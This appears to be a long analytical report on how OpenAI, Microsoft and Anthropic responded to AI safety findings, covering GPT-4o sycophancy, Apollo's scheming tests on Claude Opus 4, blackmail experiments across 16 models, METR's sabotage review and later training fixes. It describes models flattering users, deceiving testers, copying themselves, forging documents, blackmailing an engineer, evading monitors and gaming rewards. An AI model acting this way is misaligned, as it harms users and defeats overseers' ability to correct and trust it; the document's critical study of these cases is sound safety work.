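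The five-turn limit was clearly linked to the problem, and it took away something people were using. Microsoft had just written approvingly about people chatting to Bing for entertainment, including a few sessions that lasted two hours. The limit was a sensible stopgap, but a narrow one. It kept users out of the long chats in which the model misbehaved but did not change the model's tendency to answer hostility with hostility, so anyone who could provoke it within five turns would get the same behaviour as before.

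Microsoft soon began to relax the limit, raising it to six turns, then 15, and by 25 March to 20 turns per conversation and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). That was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had found the trouble. Either Microsoft had by then made some other change that controlled the behaviour, or it had decided to tolerate what remained. It did add a setting that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone, but this would not obviously stop the chatbot from making threats. To show that it had fixed the cause, Microsoft would have had to test the model in long, hostile conversations before and after its changes and publish the results.

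### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

GPT-4o's fault was nearly the opposite of Bing's. The model was prone to *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong or the agreement is harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

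The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies by combining several *reward signals*, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals determine which replies the training favours.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6, and the model learns to flatter.

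In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

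### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results of these *offline evaluations* generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

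OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (confidently making things up), but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

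OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the fault lasted less than a week, it could have reached many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

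OpenAI's decision before launch counts as absorption under the five tests. OpenAI weighed what its testers told it, which is more than Microsoft seems to have done with the posts on its forum. But it released the update unchanged, so there was no fix to test for breadth, confirmation or persistence. The later rollback doesn't change this, because OpenAI was then responding to what it saw after launch.

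Outsiders can reach this verdict only because OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the later, longer one, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

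### Was OpenAI wrong to trust its metrics?

OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call" in hindsight, but there is a reasonable defence of the decision at the time. A few people felt vaguely uneasy about the model. Experts who spend all day with chatbots have strong tastes that ordinary users may not share, and somebody will feel uneasy about almost any update. A company that let every such feeling stop a launch would release very little, and the staff with the strongest opinions would end up controlling the product.

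The defence depends on what the metrics could detect. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is a poor way to find flattery, because flattery earns thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had also just added those ratings to the training reward, so the trial partly measured the model on something it had been trained to maximise and was not an independent test of whether the update was good for people. Bing's 71% approval had a related weakness, because most people who asked it for a recipe or a hotel were presumably satisfied, and their ratings didn't measure the conversations that went badly wrong.

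Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes, again with invented numbers. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel that something is off in 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 14%. If 90% of faulty updates do well in the A/B test, against 70% of sound ones, a good result raises the chance slightly, to about 17%. If the test had measured sycophancy directly, so that only 10% of faulty updates passed, the same good result would have cut the chance to about 2%, and OpenAI would have been right to overrule its testers.

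The testers' feeling was weak evidence, and even with a 17% chance of a fault, the update was probably fine. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to check. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few dozen prompts in which the user was wrong, angry or about to do something rash, and compared the old and new models' replies. If this check would have found the fault, a 17% chance was enough to justify a delay as long as a bad launch would do more than about six times the harm of waiting. Waiting a week would have done OpenAI little harm, because it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle.

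OpenAI's strongest defense is that nobody had used the word "sycophancy". A complaint about tone might be about emoji, so it would be unfair to expect the company to work out the exact fault from that alone. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what they meant.

### OpenAI's promised changes

In the May post OpenAI promised to:

- approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as able to block it;
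- add an optional "alpha" phase, in some cases, in which interested users try a model early;
- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

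Most of these concern how much OpenAI measures or tells people, but the rule on blocking launches changes what happens when testers' impressions conflict with metrics. OpenAI committed to stopping a launch on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. If OpenAI had followed that rule in April, the doubts about GPT-4o could have been enough to hold the update back. The wording is firmer than the "may consider" that Stelling and colleagues found in many safety frameworks, although OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly.

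This reform does much better on the five tests than the launch did. In a dated document, OpenAI named the finding, the bad decision and the rule that follows from it, so the link is about as clear as it ever gets for outsiders. The rule is also broader than the incident. A company that only wanted to avoid another embarrassment over flattery could have just added a sycophancy test, which would have left it as exposed as before to the next fault that its metrics missed.

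It is less certain that the fix to the model itself was broad. Restoring the old version removed the new flattery, but OpenAI had been worrying about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, so the old version was probably not free of it. In its first post, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would address the cause more directly. It did not make clear in either post whether it would keep the thumbs-up signal in the reward. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, but a user who wants to hear that he is right can use that control to get more agreement.

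The reform was weak on confirmation because OpenAI wrote the account, designed the changes and would decide whether it had kept to them, and it did not announce a role for an outside tester. Its promise to block launches would make no difference until there was a launch to block.

Persistence therefore has to be judged by what OpenAI does when following the rule would hurt its business. A sycophancy score in a later system card would show that the company still ran the test, but not that a bad score could delay a release. Much better evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model that users in the trial liked because its testers distrusted the behaviour. Similarly, safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. But those concerns were more serious than an odd tone, and a company might act on them whether or not it had made any promise about GPT-4o.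 In the NTSB's terms, the promises of May 2025 merited "Open—Acceptable Response", the grade for a good plan that the recipient has yet to carry out.

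## Claude Opus 4: an outside tester advised against deployment

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for blind spots in its own testing of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that an early snapshot deceived people more than any model it had studied before, and advised against deployment. This warning was much more specific than the doubts about GPT-4o at about the same time, in April 2025, when testers could say only that the model felt slightly off. Anthropic published Apollo's findings and advice in its system card in May. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the launch, includes transcripts, results for the released model and some second thoughts about the advice.

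### How Apollo built its tests

Apollo used tests it first published in December 2024. They measure *in-context scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions, for reasons it finds in the material it is given. In one scenario, the model moderates content for a fictional social media company and can use a computer. It learns that the company is about to replace it with a model built to maximise engagement, and it has access to the server where the company will put the new model. It can accept being replaced or secretly copy itself to that server in the new model's place. In another scenario, the model takes an exam after learning that its developers will remove some of its knowledge if it scores too high. Apollo checks whether it does badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

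Apollo also varies how hard its instructions push the model:

- In *Strong Goal Nudge*, Apollo gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and adds that nothing else matters.
- In *No Nudge*, Apollo gives the goal without the extra push.
- In *No Goal*, which Apollo uses only for the exam, the model gets no goal at all.

A model that lies after Apollo tells it that nothing else matters may just be following that instruction too zealously. If it sandbags without being given a goal, it must have picked up the motive in training. Apollo considers the No Goal setting the only clean measure of what a model tends to do, because results in the other two settings also depend on whether the model can work out that scheming would help.

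### What the early snapshot did

Under the strong nudge, the snapshot schemed much more often than earlier models. Even without a nudge, it schemed at least occasionally on almost every test. When Apollo asked about its actions afterwards, it sometimes kept up the deception.

In the most extreme transcript, the snapshot worked for a fictional farming company and wanted to preserve a policy of kinder treatment for animals. It wrote a "legally binding" document committing the company to the policy for ten years, with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders and a $5 billion penalty for backing out. It then drafted a press release announcing the commitment, saved copies of itself in hidden files, and wrote programs to restore these files if anyone deleted them. Finally, it packaged everything for possible transfer to the replacement model's server. Apollo saw weaker versions of this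 behaviour in several other transcripts, including a few without a nudge, which surprised the testers.

The plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting, because the snapshot had set up its scheduled task incorrectly. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo concluded that it was not capable enough for its scheming to cause a catastrophe.

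### What Apollo advised and later reworded

Despite that conclusion, Apollo told Anthropic that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo based this advice on how often the snapshot deceived people when deception was useful, rather than on how much damage it could do. Advising against internal use was a strong step because it would have kept Anthropic's own engineers from using the snapshot.

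Apollo later said it was still unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards would surround it, and it found it hard to predict real-world behaviour from such artificial scenarios. It called the advice a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot before further investigation and safety training. It also offered wording it thought would have been more accurate, which warned that everyday users were likely to encounter some deception and recommended finding out why the snapshot schemed, especially without a nudge.

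The new wording is more useful but easier to satisfy. The sentence Anthropic published in May set no conditions for deployment to become acceptable. The later version includes two, an investigation and more training, and Anthropic had already done some of both. The original wording is the better main basis for assessing Anthropic's decision, though Apollo did not intend it as a permanent veto on Claude Opus 4.

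### Anthropic's explanation and the missing dataset

Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely matched what it had already seen. It attributed them "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot deferring far too readily to harmful system prompts. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal above all else, and it never used a prompt asking for an ordinary helpful, honest assistant. Anthropic also pointed to signs that the scenarios were artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", but it still called the increase in scheming since its previous model highly concerning.

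There was plenty of independent evidence for this fault. In Anthropic's own simulations, early versions of the model would order fentanyl and stolen identity information when a system prompt gave them the role of a dark web shopping assistant. In another test, early versions almost always followed system prompt instructions to promote sham medical products through a medical advice app.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only dataset in its later training that contained harmful system prompts. It put the dataset back, but did not think the omission was the only cause, and needed several other changes to its training methods to control the problem. On the sham-medicine test, the final model's rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Elsewhere it complied very rarely, usually only when the tester also wrote much of its reply.

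Restoring the dataset was a correction in the FDA's sense. A corrective action would also have addressed how an important dataset could go missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic did take that extra step with another fault. Early versions of the model sometimes acted as if they were the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's research papers, because about 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining data. Anthropic trained most of this behaviour out of the model. It also began adding markers to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from future training.

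Anthropic named the fault, traced part of it to a specific mistake and described what it changed, which is good evidence of a link between the fault and the changes. It is much harder to say what Apollo's advice added, because Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour and would presumably have restored the dataset anyway.

### Anthropic's own evidence for the fix

Anthropic's main evidence came from an AI auditor, a version of Claude that questioned the model under test, invented tools and situations for it, and tried new approaches when one failed. Researchers wrote 207 starting instructions for the auditor, some of which set up scenarios similar in spirit to Apollo's. Another Claude model scored the conversations on ten kinds of behaviour, including deception and self-preservation. Based partly on 414 conversations with the final model, Anthropic said the model's behaviour in scenarios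 like Apollo's was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

Because the auditor could adapt, these tests were harder to pass by accident than a fixed list of questions. But Anthropic designed the audit, used its own models as auditor and judge, and interpreted the results. It had also used a few dozen prompts from the same auditing tool in training, which weakens the audit as a held-out test. Anthropic later reported that those prompts had no noticeable effect, even on the behaviours they targeted. If so, they barely weakened the audit, and the improvement must have come mostly from the broader changes.

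Anthropic disclosed one related fault that it had not fixed. When the final model believed it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic regarded this as another form of excessive deference, because the model was following the lead of an earlier copy of itself. The company had added training against the behaviour only very late, and most of it remained. Anthropic was not alarmed, because the model rarely started an escape attempt and the company trusted its security to stop one. Even so, the fault is evidence that the deference problem was not solved.

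### Apollo's results for the released model

Commentators on the system card were surprised that Anthropic had not asked Apollo back to test the final model. The card's original edition supports part of their complaint, because Anthropic admitted there that it had no results from Apollo's tests on that model.

Apollo did test the released model and published the results after the launch. Neither company mentions an invitation in its account, and Apollo would not have needed one to test a publicly available model. Apollo says only that it had Anthropic's permission to compare the two versions. The published transcripts are dated late April for the snapshot and late May for the released model. Apollo makes up the dates in its scenarios but tries to keep them believable, so they probably show roughly when it ran the tests. If so, Anthropic had less than a month for whatever retraining it did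 after Apollo tested the snapshot.

Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. It did better on five of the seven tests and worse on one. That count alone is weak evidence, because if each of those six results had been equally likely to go either way, five or more would have improved about 11% of the time (7 in 64). Apollo's pooled comparison of all the runs is stronger evidence, since the two versions' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With the strong nudge, the released model did better on four tests and worse on three, and its overall scheming rate did not change significantly.

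These results don't fit Anthropic's explanation well. If excessive deference caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have reduced scheming most under the strongest instructions, but the reduction came under the weakest. Anthropic could reply that it had trained the model to resist *harmful* instructions, and that promoting renewable energy isn't harmful. A model could learn to refuse to sell sham medicine and still take "nothing else matters" literally when the goal sounds good. This is plausible, but it would mean that the training did not remove the tendency to deceive people for a good cause, which the snapshot showed when it forged documents to protect farm animals.

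Apollo found that, even after the reduction, the released model schemed more without a nudge than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so Anthropic's claim that the final model was "roughly in line with other deployed models" also needs qualifying. The claim may hold for the strongest models from other companies, since Apollo found that more capable models schemed more on average.

The fix was therefore partial in breadth. Apollo had not given Anthropic the full details of its tests, so they were reasonably close to being held out, although the general method was public. The results cover only seven artificial tasks, and scheming rates varied widely between them. Apollo found that models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 1% of runs, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. In the NTSB's terms, Anthropic's response deserved "Open—Acceptable Response" at launch, and Apollo's results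 would not have been enough to change that status to closed.

### Launching without a retest

Anthropic approved the launch without outside evidence that its fix had worked on the tests that prompted Apollo's advice. It therefore failed the test of confirmation at launch, and the later results only partly make up for this because they came too late to influence the decision. Apollo had already built the tests, so running them on the release candidate would probably have added little time to Anthropic's schedule.

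The omission does not show that Anthropic ignored Apollo or that the fix failed. A retest might not have changed the decision, since Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, and the released version schemed less without a nudge. Anthropic could reasonably have launched even after seeing Apollo's later results.

A retest would also have shown Anthropic that the strong-nudge results had barely changed, which it could have reported in its system card. Apollo might have found new problems too, because testers tend to keep finding a model's most glaring fault, which can hide others. The snapshot followed instructions so readily that Apollo could not easily tell whether anything else was making it scheme. With most of that tendency gone, a second round would have had a better chance of finding other causes.

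It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice against internal use. Before the launch, Anthropic's employees used something close to the final model for ordinary work. The company also analysed data from people's use of an "intermediate snapshot", but did not say how that snapshot related to the one Apollo had tested. The employees who tried the near-final models reported more than 100 issues, none of which Anthropic considered a major new concern about alignment. This is mildly reassuring about the near-final version, but it does not show whether anyone used the version Apollo had warned about.

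### Why ASL-3 was not a response to Apollo

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional" measure because it was concerned about weapons, and Apollo did not know which safety level the model would have.

Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older, looser ASL-2 standard because it was less capable in the areas that the framework covered. Anthropic also thought Sonnet 4 was much better aligned than its recent models, but that was not why it chose the lighter safeguards.

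Anthropic's framework required tests of a model's ability to assist with weapons, carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. It also required the company to make a case that misalignment risks were acceptable, but only for future models above a capability threshold that Claude Opus 4 had not reached. The framework therefore would not have required a delay, however often the model schemed. Anthropic deserves credit for retraining the model voluntarily, but outsiders could not have predicted from the framework what it would do.

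### Can a developer withhold a checkpoint it never meant to release?

Apollo advised against releasing the snapshot it tested, and Anthropic never released it. But Anthropic would almost certainly have replaced an unfinished version that had a known fault even without Apollo's advice.

Developers test early to find faults while they are still easy to fix. If critics give no credit for fixing an early snapshot, a developer has less reason to show one to outsiders. It might wait until the model is nearly finished, when changing anything would delay the launch. Outsiders would then see more dramatic confrontations between testers and developers, but the models would probably be no safer.

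The reply is right about why early testing is valuable, but the fact that Anthropic didn't release an early snapshot isn't evidence of restraint. Anthropic should get credit for what it changed in the model between the snapshot and the release. That record is fairly good, since several rounds of training removed most of the compliance with harmful instructions. On the test of difference, Anthropic changed the model, but there is no sign that it gave anything up by releasing the model later or to fewer people. It has not published its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the work delayed the launch, and it announced no restriction on access in response to the scheming.

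An early test can also oblige a developer to show that later changes fixed the problem. Anthropic told the public that an outside tester, Apollo, had advised against deployment, and its main answer was that the model had since changed. That answer depended on the later version, which Apollo had not yet tested.

### Later scrutiny by METR

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), finalised in October 2025, considers whether Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. It examines nine ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or planting weaknesses in code, and concludes that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It describes the exercise as practice for making the case that the framework would require for more capable models.

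Anthropic also commissioned an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw an unredacted version of the report and other internal documents, asked staff questions, and had permission to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. After Anthropic revised the report, the final review listed 12, three of them significant. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

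This agreement is weaker evidence about Apollo's warning than it may appear, because Apollo had never claimed that the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. Apollo later said its concern was that ordinary users would encounter deception. A model could pose almost no risk of catastrophic sabotage and still mislead its users fairly often.

METR's doubts about Anthropic's audit matter more because Anthropic had relied on that audit when it said the scheming was under control. METR thought that Claude Opus 4 might recognise tests, or pursue a bad goal, without mentioning either in its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's own experiments gives this some support. The model had to take a harmful action at least once in 5,000 rounds, but never on a message from a safety test, because monitors checked those messages and ignored the ones from real users. Without any written reasoning, Claude Opus 4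 succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic cautioned that the two kinds of message were easy to tell apart, but still called the improvement concerning.

METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that gets worse scores for revealing bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the report, acknowledged "internal miscommunications" on the subject, and said that METR's questions had helped speed up changes to how it trained later models. Anthropic clearly acted on an outsider's question, although the change came too late for Claude Opus 4. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment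 in that model was unlikely, mainly because its abilities were so limited.

METR had limited access and, by the time it published, had managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR says Anthropic made no changes.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it had already prepared another sabotage risk report, this time to comply with its own framework, and planned to publish it shortly afterwards. METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March. The equivalent report for Claude Opus 4 had come about five months after launch, so the outside review now happens much closer to release.

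That is good evidence that the reviews have continued, but weaker evidence that the fix has lasted. To check the fix, somebody would have to run Apollo's tests on each later model and compare the rates with those for Claude Opus 4. Even then, a lower rate of scheming might mean that Anthropic had fixed the fault, or only that the model had recognised the tests. While METR was finishing its 2025 review, Anthropic reported warning signs that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could recognise when they were being tested.

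## The blackmail test: contrived finding, narrow patch or general fix?

The most widely reported finding about Claude Opus 4 came from Anthropic's own tests, not Apollo's. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

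Anthropic designed this scenario to leave Claude Opus 4 only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic reported that the model tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when the replacement had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

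The results describe the model Anthropic released. Before launch, Anthropic had trained away most of the model's compliance with harmful system prompts, but the blackmail remained. The company called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% rate is compatible with this because it applies only after a tester has set up the blackmail scenario.

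Anthropic was not very worried about the blackmail finding, because Claude Opus 4 nearly always described what it was doing openly and showed no tendency to blackmail in ordinary contexts. Those may be good reasons to accept a risk, but the finding did not change the model's release. Anthropic could still act on it in later models.

### The same trap for 16 models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study, carried out with outside researchers, that put 16 models from several developers in a similar position. The study used the term *agentic misalignment* for harmful actions a model takes to protect its goals or its existence while working on its own with tools. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the design. The researchers gave each model the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails revealing that the company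 was adopting a more global outlook and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The model also learned that the remaining decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds anyway.

A reply counted as blackmail only if another Claude model judged it an attempt at blackmail and an automatic text search found the right email address and threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

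These results made it unlikely that Anthropic had made a mistake unique to Claude Opus 4. They were also convenient for Anthropic, because a fault that every developer shares looks less like negligence by any one of them.

The researchers also varied the scenario. The Decoder reported that many models still chose blackmail when their goals did not conflict with the company's plans but it was replacing them to get better performance. In a test of corporate espionage, every model leaked confidential documents at least sometimes. In the most extreme test, most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Explicit rules against endangering people or using their private affairs as leverage made harmful behaviour less common but did not stop it. Without a threat or a conflict of goals, the models almost always behaved harmlessly, which is good evidence that these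 pressures caused the harmful behaviour.

### What the critics objected to

Anthropic's researchers were among the first to point out that their tests were artificial. They acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace usually offers other options, and they called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". *Good Models, Bad Choices* went further, arguing that the results reflected corner cases, because nobody had seen such dramatic misbehaviour in real use, and that the models must be quite safe if it took a skilled team to make them misbehave this way.

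Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute made a more detailed criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers who had raised apes reported impressive feats, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but when he reviewed the recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Much of what looked like language could have been an ape making signs until someone gave it food.

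Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in much of the research on scheming. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions, described models as if they had beliefs and desires, and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming rather than following instructions. They argued that the blackmail scenario showed that models could produce harmful behaviour, but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. They compared this to a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but nobody would call that an existential risk.

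The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal doesn't fit the June study well, because the study counted how often the behaviour occurred, included control conditions and tested 16 models. The criticism about prevalence is much stronger, because a company cannot use a 96% rate from a scenario built to produce blackmail to estimate how often its email assistant will blackmail anyone.

Whether the model is "really" scheming also matters less than it may seem, because a model with access to a company's email can send the threat while playing a part, and that is just as bad for the engineer who receives it. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage does not predict what he will do at home. The distinction between acting and scheming is still useful for choosing a fix, since a model acting out a familiar story needs different training from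 one with a lasting goal of its own.

### Turning the objection into a prediction

All tests are artificial in some way, so nearly any test can fairly be called contrived. The objection is more than a dismissal when critics predict what would happen under more realistic conditions and somebody tests the prediction.

Anthropic's point about forced choices meets this rule fairly well. It implies that a model with an honest way to argue for its survival will usually use it, and Anthropic observed this preference in Claude Opus 4. Summerfield and colleagues also suggested a test, which was to put the same conflict of instructions into a harmless story, but they did not run it.

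One online critic of the June study rewrote the scenario. The replacement became an ordinary change of supplier, with an OpenAI model used for one product feature, and the employees behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed somebody in 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half. In other runs, it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical problems with the new model. The critic then removed a system-prompt instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals, and saw no signs of self-preservation in 10 runs of one version. But removing the instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

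This experiment was small and informal, but it is more useful than either side's general arguments. It suggests that the blackmail depended heavily on the staged scenario, but that the model still tended to resist replacement in more ordinary settings as long as the prompt encouraged it to think about its goals. A business might write such an instruction without meaning any harm.

Another version of the objection is that the models recognised an obvious fiction and played along. If so, we would expect more blackmail when a model says it is in a test. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports that the study found the opposite for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the simplest version of the role-play objection, although a model's statement is imperfect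 evidence of what it has detected, and a model absorbed in a story might say that the story is real.

Recent incidents also count against the claim that such things never happen in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a volunteer maintaining the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion of a real person, though it was not blackmail, and a single incident does not establish a rate. AI agents also broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

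### Simulating a model's deployment

OpenAI has developed a more systematic way to find out how a model will behave in ordinary conditions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
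2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that as a forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The team tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its method after the model's release. It also compared the simulation with a more traditional test using prompts that had caused trouble in the past. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the traditional test.

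The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall, though the simulation did better when rates changed substantially. The simulation also underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Tools are particularly hard to simulate because their responses can depend on a website or file that has since changed.

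The method answers part of the "contrived" objection very well. Its prompts come from real users, so they are realistic almost by definition, and the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use. The method would have suited the flattery problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o in April 2025, because flattery shows up in ordinary conversations and a grader could have compared the old and new versions' replies to the same users.

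This method is much less suited to blackmail. The main experiments excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and customers who build their own products on its models, which is where a model is most likely to have access to a company's email. They also examined only one reply at a time. A developer would need about 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of something that happens in 3 of every 100,000. A simulation could confirm that blackmail is very rare in ordinary chats, which nobody disputed, but it would provide little evidence about how an agent behaves in an unusual and dangerous position. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping traditional stress tests for such cases.

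### Training on the test and training on reasons

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The longer technical version of the post explains how Anthropic achieved this, and its account of the first models to improve is less flattering than their scores.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in the safety training for the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, without tools. When a model acted alone with access to email, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the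 scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often, on average, each copy misbehaved across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Amounts are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Additional training material | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
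|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

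The most interesting result comes from the copy trained on advice chats, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. In the blackmail test, the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act, so the test was held out for that copy but not for the copies trained on scenarios similar to the test.

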